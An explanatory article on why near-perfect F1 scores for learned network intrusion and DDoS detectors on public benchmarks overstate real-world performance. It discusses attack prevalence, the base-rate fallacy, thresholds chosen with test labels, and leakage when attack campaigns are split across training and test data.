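# Why high F1 scores on clean benchmark datasets can overstate the performance of learned intrusion and DDoS detectors

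## How does a learned detector work, and what does its F1 score measure?

A network intrusion detection system monitors traffic and raises an alarm when it finds something that looks like an attack. Older systems, such as the open-source program Snort, compare traffic with hand-written rules that describe known attacks. A learned detector uses a machine-learning model that engineers train on recorded traffic, adjusting the model until it separates attacks from other traffic. Learned detectors are commonly used to detect denial-of-service (DoS) attacks, in which an attacker floods a server or ties up its connections until ordinary users cannot reach it. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, the traffic comes from many machines at once.

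Researchers mostly test learned detectors on a handful of public datasets and summarise the result in an F1 score, a number between 0 and 1 that combines the share of attacks the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Scores above 0.99 are common, but the same models often do much worse on traffic that differs from their training data in ordinary ways. This is partly because of what goes into the model and partly because of what the score counts.

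### From packets to an alarm

Computers send data in packets. Each packet has a header, which contains addresses and protocol details, and usually a payload, which is the content. Most current detectors do not read the payload. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons: encryption hides the payload, privacy rules restrict access to it, and a fast link carries too much of it to inspect.

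The detector works on flows, each of which is a summary record of one exchange between two network endpoints. Software builds a flow by grouping packets from the same time window that have the same source address, source port, destination address, destination port and transport protocol. (A port is a number that identifies a service on a machine.) *A Survey of Network-based Intrusion Detection Data Sets* (Ring, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2019) notes that tools can convert packets into flows but not flows into packets. A detector that works on flows therefore can't use any packet information that the flow records leave out.

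The program CICFlowMeter, which produced several of the best-known datasets, groups packets into flows and computes numbers, called features, that describe each flow. According to the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS*, the first packet determines which direction counts as forward. TCP opens and closes connections explicitly, so a TCP flow normally ends with the packet that closes the connection. UDP has no such packet, so a UDP flow ends after a timeout, for instance 600 seconds. The program then computes more than 80 features for the flow, including its duration, the packets and bytes sent each way, and the gaps between packets.

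The choice of timeout changes how many records the same traffic produces. For the dataset in *UGR’16*, Maciá Fernández, Camacho and colleagues used routers that closed a record after 15 seconds without a packet or 30 minutes of activity. A UDP exchange with one packet every 20 seconds for five minutes would produce about fifteen records under those settings, but only one under a 600-second timeout.

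The model takes the features of a flow and returns a score, which is higher the more the flow resembles an attack. Most published detectors classify each flow on its own. If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also produces more false alarms. *A Hybrid CNN-LSTM Intrusion Detection Framework for Cybersecurity in Smart Renewable Energy* (2026) puts the best threshold near 0.48 because F1 peaks there. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) instead sets the threshold so that 1% of the benign (non-attack) flows in a separate tuning sample trigger an alarm. That method needs no attack examples, whereas a threshold that maximises F1 is suited to the mix of attacks and benign traffic in the data at hand.

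### Learning from attacks, or only from normal traffic

A supervised classifier trains on flows labeled benign or attack. A typical example is the random forest, which consists of many decision trees, each trained on a different random part of the data. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a flow's features, such as whether the flow lasted more than two seconds or whether the server sent back fewer than 100 bytes, and then classifies the flow. The share of trees that classify it as an attack can serve as the score.

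A normal-only detector trains on traffic that its builders assume to be benign and flags whatever departs from it. An autoencoder does this with a neural network that has a narrow middle. The first half squeezes the features of a flow, say 80 numbers, into perhaps ten; the second half tries to rebuild the original 80 from those ten. Write x for the original features and x̂ for the rebuilt ones. The score is the reconstruction error:

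s(x) = (x₁ − x̂₁)² + (x₂ − x̂₂)² + … + (x₈₀ − x̂₈₀)²

Training makes this error small on benign flows. Ten numbers cannot hold all the information about a flow, so the network has to use regularities, such as packet count and byte count rising together in ordinary web traffic. It rebuilds a flow poorly when the flow breaks these regularities, and that flow gets a high score. Training uses no attack labels, but researchers still need them to measure how well the detector works.

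Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, points out that labels are expensive and error-prone, especially for new threats. Models of normal behaviour avoid that expense, but they tend to flag benign traffic that is merely rare, and they may learn to treat attacks as normal. Maciá Fernández and colleagues acknowledge that such detectors also treat "anomalous" and "malicious" as the same thing. The first run of a new backup system is anomalous but harmless, while a malicious login with a stolen password may not be anomalous.

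### What the F1 score counts

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 flows, 1,000 of which belong to attacks. Each flow falls into one of the four cells of a table called the confusion matrix.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack flows | 950 true positives (TP) | 50 false negatives (FN) | 1,000 |
| Benign flows | 90 false positives (FP) | 8,910 true negatives (TN) | 9,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged flows that are attacks: TP/(TP + FP) = 950/1,040 = 0.913. Recall, also called the detection rate, is the share of attack flows that the detector flags: TP/(TP + FN) = 950/1,000 = 0.950. The false positive rate is the share of benign flows that the detector flags: FP/(FP + TN) = 90/9,000 = 0.010.

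The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which simplifies to a formula in the raw counts:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For the table, this gives 1,900/2,040 = 0.931. Because F1 is a harmonic mean, it stays close to the smaller of precision and recall. A detector with perfect precision that finds only a tenth of the attacks gets an F1 of 0.18, while an ordinary average would give 0.55.

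The F1 formula doesn't include true negatives, so researchers tend to prefer it to accuracy, the share of all flows that the detector classifies correctly. In this example, the 8,910 easy true negatives raise accuracy to 0.986. But the number of false positives still depends on how many benign flows are in the test data, so F1 changes with the proportion of attacks even when recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

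F1 also measures performance per flow rather than per attack, and some attacks produce far more flows than others. A flood may produce a hundred thousand, while a successful break-in may produce a few dozen. In CIC-IDS2017, one of the most widely used datasets, Campos counts 251,723 denial-of-service flows and 21 flows of SQL injection, an attack that slips commands into a website's database queries. A detector that missed all 21 but flagged every one of the roughly 556,500 other attack flows, with no false alarms, would have an F1 of 0.99998.

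A model that sorts traffic into several classes has one F1 per class, and the average can differ a good deal depending on how the classes are weighted. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning based Intrusion Detection in Realistic IoT Networks* (2026) reports results for a neural network on about seven million flows in six classes. The network's average F1 is 1.00 when classes are weighted by size, but the macro average, which counts every class equally, is 0.91. Denial of service and normal traffic make up 97% of the flows and have an F1 of 1.00 each, while password-guessing attacks get 0.75 and infections 0.77. In attack-or-benign detection, F1 normally means the score for the attack class, as in the worked example.

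### Where the datasets come from

Most public datasets come from test networks. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025), a survey of 89 public datasets, attributes this to the fact that real traffic contains confidential addresses and content, there may be too much of it to record, and even experts struggle to say for certain which parts are attacks. In a test network, researchers launch the attacks themselves, so they can note when each one happens.

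KDD Cup 99 is the oldest benchmark still in wide use. The UCI KDD Archive's *KDD Cup 1999 Data* (1999) describes it as the dataset for a data-mining competition, with intrusions simulated in a military network environment. Its roughly five million training records derive from seven weeks of traffic that MIT Lincoln Laboratory generated in 1998 for DARPA, the US defence research agency. The records include details that pure flow records lack, such as the number of failed logins. Ten years later, Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues found in *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* that about 78% of the training records and 75% of the test records were duplicates. They also trained 21 models on small samples, and all 21 correctly labelled 98% of the training set. Their replacement, NSL-KDD, drops the duplicates and favours records that some of those models got wrong, but it still uses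 the 1998 traffic.

The UNSW-NB15 dataset dates from 2015. The Australian university UNSW recorded 31 hours of traffic from a commercial generator, IXIA PerfectStorm, in a Canberra laboratory and extracted about 2.5 million records covering nine types of attack.

Three more datasets come from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity at the University of New Brunswick. For CIC-IDS2017, the institute recorded a small network for five working days in July 2017 while software imitated the behaviour of 25 users. The institute's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)* includes the full timetable. Monday has only benign traffic. From Tuesday to Friday, attacks run in fixed slots. For example, a DoS tool called Hulk attacks one web server on Wednesday from 10:43 to 11:00. The institute labelled the traffic using these times and the addresses, ports and protocols. CSE-CIC-IDS2018 uses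 the same method at a larger scale on Amazon's cloud platform, where 50 machines attack an imitation company of 420 computers and 30 servers.

CICDDoS2019 covers only DDoS attacks. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity ran twelve kinds of attack on one day for training and seven on another for testing, according to its *DDoS evaluation dataset (CIC-DDoS2019)*. One of the seven, a port scan, is absent from the training day.

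Unlike the others in the group, UGR’16 has real background traffic. Maciá Fernández and colleagues collected about 16.9 billion flow records over four months in 2016 from an internet provider whose customers are companies of many sizes. In the last part of the recording, they used five of their own machines to attack twenty more of their own inside the provider's network. They also added traffic that other researchers had recorded elsewhere from a botnet, a set of hijacked computers.

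### The usual result

Published F1 scores on these datasets are mostly close to 1. Campos lists more than a dozen papers with such scores and reruns a typical experiment. Elmrabit and colleagues had reported an F1 of 0.997 for a random forest that separates attacks from benign traffic in CIC-IDS2017. Campos shuffled the flows, trained a random forest with default settings on 70% of them, tested it on the remaining 30%, and also got 0.997. A single decision tree did just as well, so reaching this score doesn't require an elaborate model. Logistic regression, which can only add up weighted features, reached 0.814.

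Detectors trained only on benign traffic now reach similar F1 scores. *IDSForge* (2026) reports 99.65% on CIC-IDS2017 and 99.89% on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 for one such detector.

Some papers explain the limits of such scores. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* reports F1 scores between 0.986 and 0.987 for four supervised models on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017. The models detect at least 99.9% of the attack flows, so false alarms account for nearly all of the shortfall from a perfect score. The paper calls the results a ceiling, not an estimate of performance in the field, because a random split puts flows from the same attack into both training and test data. The paper on the CNN-LSTM framework reports a perfect F1 for infiltration attacks and notes that the score is based on seven test flows.

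### Three things "clean" can mean

People who call a benchmark clean may mean that its labels are correct, so that every flow marked as an attack belongs to one and no flow marked benign does. Supervised classifiers learn from these labels, and any detector's F1 score depends on the labels in the test data. A timetable of attacks makes labelling easy, but labels can still be wrong if there are errors in the labelling rule or in the software that divides the traffic into flows. Researchers have since found both kinds of error in CIC-IDS2017.

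They may also mean that the traffic used as the normal example contains no attacks, which is what a normal-only detector needs most. The Monday traffic in CIC-IDS2017 has this property by design. The first hundred days of UGR’16 do not, even though its makers planted no attacks in them. Maciá Fernández and colleagues found that this period included a wave of scans against SSH, a remote-login service, from 10 to 21 April 2016. An autoencoder trained on those weeks could learn to treat scanning as normal traffic.

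A dataset can also be clean in the sense that its traffic is of known kinds and comes from one controlled network, with the same machines, scripts and attack tools in both the training and test sets. Papers seldom mention this, and correct labels do not change it. Goldschmidt and Chudá stress that every network has its own users, layout and provider, and that the same attack with the same settings will probably look different in another network.

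Researchers usually call a dataset clean when they treat its labels as correct and its normal traffic as free of attacks. Such datasets also tend to be narrow. Maciá Fernández and colleagues observe that many dataset makers choose artificial traffic because it lets them say with certainty which flows are attacks. Their own dataset, UGR'16, contains traffic from real customers, so they had to label most of it "background", which may or may not be benign.

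## Why does the same detector get a different F1 score when attacks are rarer?

F1 depends on the proportion of attacks in the test data because it includes precision, the share of alarms that are raised on attack flows rather than benign ones. The size of the effect depends on recall, the false positive rate and the proportion of attacks.

### From two error rates to an F1 score

Write r for recall, f for the false positive rate and π for prevalence, the share of flows that belong to attacks. Among N flows, πN belong to attacks and the detector flags rπN of them. It also flags f(1 − π)N benign flows. N cancels, which leaves:

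precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

F1 = 2rπ / (π(1 + r) + f(1 − π))

Take a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and leave its model and threshold untouched.

| Prevalence | True alarms per million flows | False alarms per million flows | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 495,000 | 5,000 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 1 in 10 | 99,000 | 9,000 | 0.917 | 0.952 |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 0.500 | 0.664 |
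| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 0.090 | 0.165 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 9,999 | 0.010 | 0.019 |

Once most traffic is benign, making attacks rarer hardly changes the number of false alarms, but the number of true alarms falls in proportion to prevalence. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, this detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.1% for half its alarms to be correct, and about 0.011% for nine in ten to be correct.

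Benchmark datasets are near the top of the table. Attacks make up about 13% of the flows in UNSW-NB15 and 20% in CIC-IDS2017, according to Campos's class counts.

Fourure, Javaid and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Detection*, trained a detector on a fixed set of normal examples, then added more and more anomalies to the test set. F1 rose each time, although the model had not changed. This affects comparisons between papers because some researchers move the anomalies they removed from the training data into the test set, while others discard them. The first group gets a higher F1 for the same detector.

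The formula assumes that r and f stay fixed, but they may change on another network. It gives only the part of the gap that would remain even if the detector worked as well in use as in the laboratory.

### Axelsson's argument and the number of alarms per day

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) argues that false alarms limit an intrusion detector more than missed attacks do. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a test by its error rates while ignoring how common the condition is. In the paper's first example, a medical test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

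He then imagined a site with a few tens of workstations that log 1,000,000 audit records a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, give a prevalence of 20 in a million. A detector that caught every intrusion, with a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, would have a precision of 66%. Cutting recall to 0.7 lowers precision only to 58%. With recall back at 1, a tenfold higher false positive rate lowers precision to 17%.

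Axelsson also converted the rates into a daily workload. He grouped the records into 100,000 events a day, so a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 means one false alarm a day. At 1 in 1,000, the site gets 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, and about 2% of alarms are correct. He found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff would tolerate, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most people stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false.

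He acknowledged that his prevalence figure was an assumption, and he treated all intrusions as one kind. A different figure would change the required false positive rate but would not remove the problem. Erbacher (2022) observed in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the field still lacked a clear idea of what a low false alarm rate is.

Flow detectors make far more decisions per day than Axelsson's site did. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (Alemayehu, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reports measuring a sustained 340 flows per second on an industrial test network, or about 29 million a day. A 1% false positive rate on that much benign traffic would produce about 294,000 false alarms a day. The paper's own detector had an F1 of 99.36% on CICDDoS2019 and a false positive rate of 0.61%.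 At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, its expected precision is only 14%, and the paper calculates about 7,400 false alarms an hour. These figures count one decision per flow, so grouping alarms by source or time slot would reduce the number of alarms.

DDoS attacks come in bursts, so the proportion of attack traffic changes over time. During a flood, attack flows may outnumber benign ones, and precision will look excellent. On a day with no attack, every alarm is false, recall is undefined, and a single alarm makes F1 zero. Staff can still use the false positive rate to estimate how many alarms they will have to review.

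### When almost every test flow is an attack

In many DDoS datasets, attack flows outnumber benign ones, the reverse of a working network. *XAI-SDN* (Ahmad, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) tested a random forest on the part of CICDDoS2019 that contains SYN floods, in which the attacker sends a server huge numbers of requests to open a connection. The study used one fixed split, with earlier flows for training and later ones for testing. Only 9,311 of the 1,077,798 test flows were benign. The detector missed 9 attack flows and raised 5 false alarms, a false positive rate of 5/9,311 = 0.0537%.

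Over ten random splits, the false positive rate averaged 5.77%, about a hundred times higher. On the large test set, that rate would produce about 537 false alarms. The table shows how the scores change if the missed attacks stay at 9 and only the false alarms vary. The last row shows a detector that flags every flow.

| Case | False alarms | False positive rate | Attack-class F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
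| Time-ordered split | 5 | 0.0537% | 0.99999 | 0.9996 |
| Same split with the higher rate | 537 | 5.77% | 0.9997 | 0.985 |
| Every flow flagged | 9,311 | 100% | 0.9957 | 0.498 |

With more than a million true positives in the formula, a few hundred false alarms barely change F1. Flagging everything gives an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), where π is the fraction of samples that are attacks, so at this prevalence a detector can exceed 0.995 without distinguishing attacks from benign traffic. Macro-averaged F1 is more sensitive to false alarms because it gives the benign class half the weight.

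Ahmad and colleagues consider 5.77% the more representative rate. They attribute the low rate on the time-ordered split to its benign flows being close together in time and easy to separate. But the evidence for the higher rate is weak. They describe the ten-split experiment alongside a comparison that used 10,000 training flows and 3,000 test flows. Such a test sample would hold about 26 benign flows, and 15 false alarms across ten samples would give exactly 5.77%. If the rate was calculated this way, it rests on very few flows, and the smaller training set may explain part of the difference. The standard deviation of 5.23 percentage points between splits also fits a small sample. The example still shows that the attack-class F1 could not have distinguished the two rates.

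Alemayehu and colleagues found a starker case on a held-out day of CICDDoS2019, where about 83% of the test data was attack traffic. A neural network that reads 16 consecutive flow records flagged 45% of benign traffic, while a small decision tree flagged 0.4%. Yet their F1 scores differed by less than three points, at 95.62% for the network and 98.37% for the tree. They trace most of the network's false alarms to one file with its records in random order, which put attack records into windows labelled benign. The 45% may therefore be a poor measure of the network itself, but the F1 score still didn't reveal the false alarms.

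### Averages over several classes

The attack-class F1 is often called binary F1. When a detector also classifies attacks by type, researchers usually report a macro average, which weights every class equally, or a weighted average, which weights each class by its share of the test flows.

The weighted average of recall is the share of all flows that the model classifies correctly, because multiplying each class's recall by its size gives the number of flows in that class that the model classifies correctly. The macro average of recall is also called balanced accuracy.

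In Campos's results on UNSW-NB15, a random forest sorting flows into ten classes had a weighted recall of 80.5% but a balanced accuracy of 38.2% when whole attack campaigns were kept out of training. The model was consistently right only on benign traffic, which makes up 87% of the dataset, and on a class called Generic, which makes up another 8%. The Worms class, with 174 of the 2.5 million flows, counts for a tenth of the balanced accuracy but less than a hundredth of a percent of the weighted recall.

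By these counts, a program that labelled every flow benign would have a balanced accuracy of 10%, but its weighted recall would be 87%, higher than the random forest's.

Classifiers do much better on the same data when they only have to decide whether a flow is an attack. Campos reports a balanced accuracy of 99.3% for the random forest on that task. XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of those before it, fell from 96.9% on the two-class task to 25.4% on the ten-class task. Much of the difficulty was in telling attacks apart, with many denial-of-service and Shellcode flows classified as Exploits. That confusion matters if an operator's response depends on the kind of attack, but not if they only need an alarm.

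Even a balanced accuracy of 99.3% doesn't remove the base-rate problem. For two classes, balanced accuracy is the mean of recall and the share of benign flows not flagged as attacks, so a detector scoring 99.3% could have a false positive rate as high as 1.4%. Macro averaging doesn't make F1 independent of prevalence either, because the precision of every class still depends on how many flows the other classes contribute. It also gives full weight to classes with so few test flows that their scores are mostly chance. Campos recommends publishing recall for each class together with the class sizes, which avoids having to choose an average.

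### Who chose the threshold, and with what data?

An F1 score is also calculated at one particular alarm threshold. Researchers often use labelled attacks to set that threshold, even for detectors trained only on normal traffic. *TRACE* (2026), for example, trains its model only on benign graphs of network activity, but chooses the threshold that gives the best F1 on a validation set of benign and malicious graphs. It then keeps that threshold fixed for the test. Some studies of attacks hidden in training traffic also use labels to choose thresholds.

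*TRACE* keeps its validation set separate from its test set, which is sound practice but assumes that the operator has labelled attacks in about the right proportion. The proportion matters because of the F1 formula, 2TP / (alarms + attack flows). One more alarm adds 1 to the denominator, and adds 2 to the numerator if the flow is an attack, so on average it raises F1 only when the flow's probability of being an attack is more than half the current F1. When attacks become rarer, a flow with the same anomaly score is less likely to be an attack, so the old threshold usually lets too many false alarms through.

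The proportion of attacks can vary within one dataset. *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Zhao and Hassan, 2026) uses separate validation and test periods from LANL, a dataset of logins and traffic at a US national laboratory. In the validation period 12.5% of connections are malicious, compared with 0.6% in the test period. If recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, a threshold with 90% precision in the validation period would have about 28% precision in the test period.

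Choosing the threshold on the test data itself is worse. Zhao and Hassan examined five graph-based detectors and found that one, PIKACHU, does this. They split the period after training in two, chose the threshold on the first half and applied it to the second. On a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, F1 fell by 75.3 percentage points and recall by 83.6, and the detector no longer found any attack campaign. On a simulated company network, recall stayed the same but the false positive rate rose by 34.7 points. On traffic from a campus gateway, recall and the false positive rate barely changed but precision fell by 54.5 points, which can happen when attacks are so rare that a tiny increase in the false positive rate greatly lowers precision. The comparison also changes the test period, so the threshold may not account for the whole fall.

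Fourure and colleagues point out that if the threshold flags exactly as many test examples as there are anomalies, the number of false alarms equals the number of missed anomalies, so precision, recall and F1 are equal. When a paper reports the same value for all three, the threshold was probably set using the true share of anomalies in the test set, which no operator knows in advance.

Labelled attacks can also influence when training stops. A neural network passes over its training data many times, and researchers save a copy, or checkpoint, after some of the passes. In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) measured the effect of using test labels to choose which checkpoint to report. For each of 160 trained models, they compared the checkpoint with the best test score against the last one. The score was attack detection precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and summarises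 how many attack campaigns a detector finds at each level of precision. Choosing with test labels raised the average score by 0.16 to 0.33, depending on the configuration. These detectors monitor programs and files on a single computer, so the size of the effect may not carry over to network flows.

Most of the gain from choosing each model's checkpoint by its own test score was luck. When Moon and colleagues instead chose it by the average test score of the other models in its configuration, the results came within 0.04 of those for the final checkpoint. No stopping point was generally better, so direct selection mostly picked the highest of seven noisy scores for each model. They found direct selection with test labels in four of the nine released detectors whose code they inspected. This practice inflates scores, but it did not change which detector came out ahead in the main comparisons,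 so rankings may still hold.

### Precision-recall curves and alarm budgets

A precision-recall curve avoids depending on a single threshold by plotting precision against recall across all thresholds. The area under the curve is called average precision. The curve shows whether another threshold would have worked better, but prevalence still affects it. In the experiment by Fourure and colleagues, average precision rose along with F1 as they added anomalies.

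They recommend the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on prevalence because the curve plots recall against the false positive rate. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) shows that a detector with an excellent ROC curve can still raise more false alarms than true ones. With one attack for every 100 benign examples, a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate produces 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones. Precision-recall curves reveal this problem if the test set has a realistic share of attacks. ROC curves are useful for comparing results across datasets with different proportions of attacks, while precision describes the alarms at one particular proportion. Arp and colleagues suggest cutting the ROC curve off at the highest false positive rate that staff could handle, since most of the area under it lies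 at higher rates.

Recall at a fixed alarm budget starts from the number of false alarms staff can handle. If a team can check 100 false alarms a day on a link carrying 29 million flows a day, the highest acceptable false positive rate is about 3.4 in a million. The useful score is the share of attack flows the detector catches at that rate. Changing the proportion of attacks in the test set doesn't affect this score, because the threshold is set using only benign traffic and recall is then measured only on attack traffic.

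Alemayehu and colleagues use a rule of this kind. With 20,000 benign validation examples and a false-alarm budget of 1%, they set the threshold just above the 201st-highest score, so that at most 200 examples trigger an alarm. Because the validation examples are a sample, the actual false-alarm rate will exceed 1% about half the time even if traffic never changes. Allowing only 176 alarms would reduce that risk to 5%. Neighbouring flows resemble each other, so the sample is less informative than 20,000 independent examples would be, and changes in traffic add error.

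A tighter budget doesn't have to reduce recall much. On the time-ordered part of their CICDDoS2019 experiment, tightening the budget from 1% to 0.1% raised the share of missed attacks only from 0.08% to 0.11% and cut false alarms from about 7,400 an hour to 313. Even 313 an hour is about 7,500 a day, so a budget that sounds strict as a percentage may be far too loose for a small team.

Many test sets are too small to show that a detector raises only a few false alarms per million flows. If a detector raises no false alarms on n independent benign flows, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 3.4 in a million would take nearly 900,000 benign flows without a false alarm. The XAI-SDN test had 9,311 benign flows, so at best it could have shown a rate below about 0.03%, and a rate of that size would mean more than 9,000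 false alarms a day on the same link.

The alert budget also has to be applied in real time. Researchers sometimes rank everything in the test period by score and count the attacks among the top 100, but an operator can't wait until the period ends to choose which alarms to read. Moon and colleagues replayed saved scores in two-hour blocks with a cap of ten alerts. In one dataset, the cap discarded both alerts that pointed to the attack because earlier alerts had filled the queue. In another, the same cap kept alerts for both attack campaigns, but a cap of five dropped them.

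## How far do scores fall when whole attack campaigns are kept out of training?

Precision and F1 depend on recall and the false positive rate, which researchers measure on test flows. Those measurements are useful only if the test flows are new to the model, but under the usual random split, many are nearly identical to flows in the training data.

### Near-copies on both sides of the split

An attack campaign is one run of an attack, usually by a program that repeats a single action. For example, a password-guessing tool connects to a login service, tries a password, gets a refusal and connects again. Each attempt produces a flow, and the flows have nearly the same duration, packet count and byte count because the tool, its settings, the server and the network stay the same.

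If one run of a password-guessing attack produces 1,000 flows, and a researcher shuffles the dataset and trains on 70% of it, about 700 of those flows go into training and about 300 into the test set. The chance that none of a test flow's ten most similar flows from the run is in the training data is about 0.3¹⁰, or six in a million. A program that only copied the label of the most similar training flow would therefore get practically all 300 right without learning anything about password guessing. That result would be little evidence of how well the program would detect next month's run, when the attacker may use another tool against another server. This is a form of leakage, because the training data reveals answers that would not be available in real use.

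*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* removed 384,746 exact duplicates, or 18%, from the 2,099,971 flows in the corrected CIC-IDS2017. Compared with Campos's class counts for the same data, port scans and infiltration fell from 230,869 flows to 7,731, while no other attack class lost any. A port scan sends the same tiny probe to many ports, so its records are often identical once the port number is removed. Password guesses differ by a few bytes or milliseconds, so removing exact duplicates leaves all these near-copies in the data.

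*The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026) measured this kind of leakage in the related field of encrypted traffic classification. On one dataset, a classifier that received only the identifier of the recording session had a macro F1 of 0.983 under a random split and exactly zero when whole sessions were held out. With the same change, the score of AppScanner, a classifier that uses the traffic itself, fell from 0.996 to 0.640.

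### Leaving out one campaign at a time

The remedy is to keep each campaign whole:

1. Assign every attack flow to a campaign, using the attack timetable, the addresses and the tool. Divide the benign traffic into blocks too, for instance by day.
2. Set aside one campaign, together with a block of benign traffic.
3. Using only the remaining data, scale the features, rebalance the classes, train the model and choose the threshold.
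4. Run the model on the flows set aside, and count the hits, misses and false alarms.
5. Return those flows to the pool, set aside the next campaign and train a new model. Continue until every campaign has served as the test once.
6. Add up the counts to get F1, and list the recall for each campaign.

A class needs at least two campaigns, so that when one is held out the model still has examples of that class to train on. *On Designing Machine Learning Models for Malicious Network Traffic Classification* (2019) could use only six of 13 botnet recordings from a Czech university, three from each of two botnets, because the other botnets appeared in one recording each. The study trained on two recordings of a botnet and tested on the third.

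A large dataset may also hold little independent evidence, because many of its flows can come from the same campaign. By Campos's count, the 556,556 attack flows in CIC-IDS2017 come from 14 experiments. Fard, Komarov and Wunder (2026), in *Cross-Layer Intrusion Detection in 5G O-RAN*, worked with 42 recorded runs on a mobile test network and found that a random split would put parts of 41 of them in both the training and test data. They kept each run whole instead, but that left only one benign run in each test set. The false alarm rate per run could then only have been 0% or 100%, so they did not report one.

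### What Campos found

Campos applied the procedure to four datasets, using random forest and XGBoost models that label each flow as benign or attack. The table gives the results for three of the datasets. Each F1 is the highest score across four limits on tree depth, and the last two columns describe the better of the two models.

| Dataset, campaigns held out | Random forest F1 | XGBoost F1 | Precision | Recall |
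|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 0.519 | 0.596 | 0.801 | 0.474 |
| CIC-IDS2017, corrected | 0.905 | 0.949 | 0.989 | 0.912 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.767 | 0.580 | 0.870 | 0.686 |

On the original CIC-IDS2017, the best score with whole attack campaigns kept out of training is 0.596, from a model that misses more than half of the attack flows. The random forest's score fell from 0.997 under the random split to 0.519 when campaigns were held out.

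Campos concludes that near-perfect published results are largely artefacts of flawed evaluation, especially leakage. The drop on CIC-IDS2017 is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because something besides the split also changed.

The models also changed. The random-split forest used default settings and all the benign traffic in its training split. In the stricter runs, Campos limited the trees to between 3 and 10 levels and discarded part of the benign training traffic. The depth limit may have hurt the forest on CIC-IDS2017, where F1 rose from 0.289 at depth 3 to 0.519 at depth 10 and might have kept rising with deeper trees. It probably didn't hurt XGBoost, whose F1 stayed between 0.577 and 0.596 at every depth. Discarding benign traffic usually makes a model raise more alarms, which lowers precision and raises recall. But F1 is low here mainly because recall is low. With a recall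 of 0.474, even perfect precision would give an F1 of only 0.643. The changes to the models are therefore unlikely to explain most of the fall, although Campos did not test this with a random split that used the same depth limits and rebalancing.

Most of the 0.40 gap on the original data depends on errors in that data. The same strict procedure gives 0.949 on the corrected version, which repairs faults in how software built and labelled the flows. Campos ran no random split on that version, but even a perfect score would be only 0.051 higher. The random split may still have inflated the score of 0.997 on the original data. If an error affects a whole campaign in the same way, a random split puts that error in both the training and test sets, and the model can score well by learning it.

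Some held-out campaigns are also a new kind of attack. Public datasets do not number their campaigns, so Campos approximated some of them by day. All the denial-of-service attacks in CIC-IDS2017 happened on one day, so he merged them into one class and treated each tool as a separate experiment. Hulk floods a server with requests, while Slowloris holds many slow connections open. A model tested on Slowloris has therefore not been trained on that tool. Campos calls this a conservative test and argues that flow features do not preserve differences between tools. His argument seems doubtful for Hulk and Slowloris, since the features include duration and packet rate. DDoS and botnet traffic have one experiment each, so holding either out tests the model on an unseen class.

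UNSW-NB15 is the exception among Campos's datasets, with a random forest still reaching 99.3% balanced accuracy on the two-class task when tested on held-out campaigns. Every class in that dataset has four experiments, so the model had always trained on other examples of the attack it was tested on.

### Changing only the split

Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, come closer to isolating the effect. They used 3.6 million flows from a network of smart devices, with the attack traffic in 126 capture files. They trained LightGBM, a relative of XGBoost, to tell attacks from benign traffic, and used the same settings for a random split and a split that held out whole captures.

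| Features | Recall, random split | Recall, captures held out | Macro F1, random split | Macro F1, captures held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 93.5% | 80.6% | 88.0% | 88.4% |
| Without host addresses | 93.7% | 79.7% | 88.0% | 88.1% |
| Flow behaviour only | 94.5% | 89.3% | 88.7% | 92.6% |

Recall falls by 5 to 14 points when captures are held out, yet macro F1 stays level or rises. In the last row, precision rose from 73.4% to 86.8%, which more than made up for the lost recall. Roy and Minu treat the higher recall under the random split as inflation that comes with more false alarms. The mix of test traffic may also contribute. Attacks make up 86% of the flows in the captures of one attack type and 0.12% in those of another, so precision depends on which captures are in the test set. Over three random draws, the held-out macro F1 in these rows had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points,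 larger than any of the differences in macro F1.

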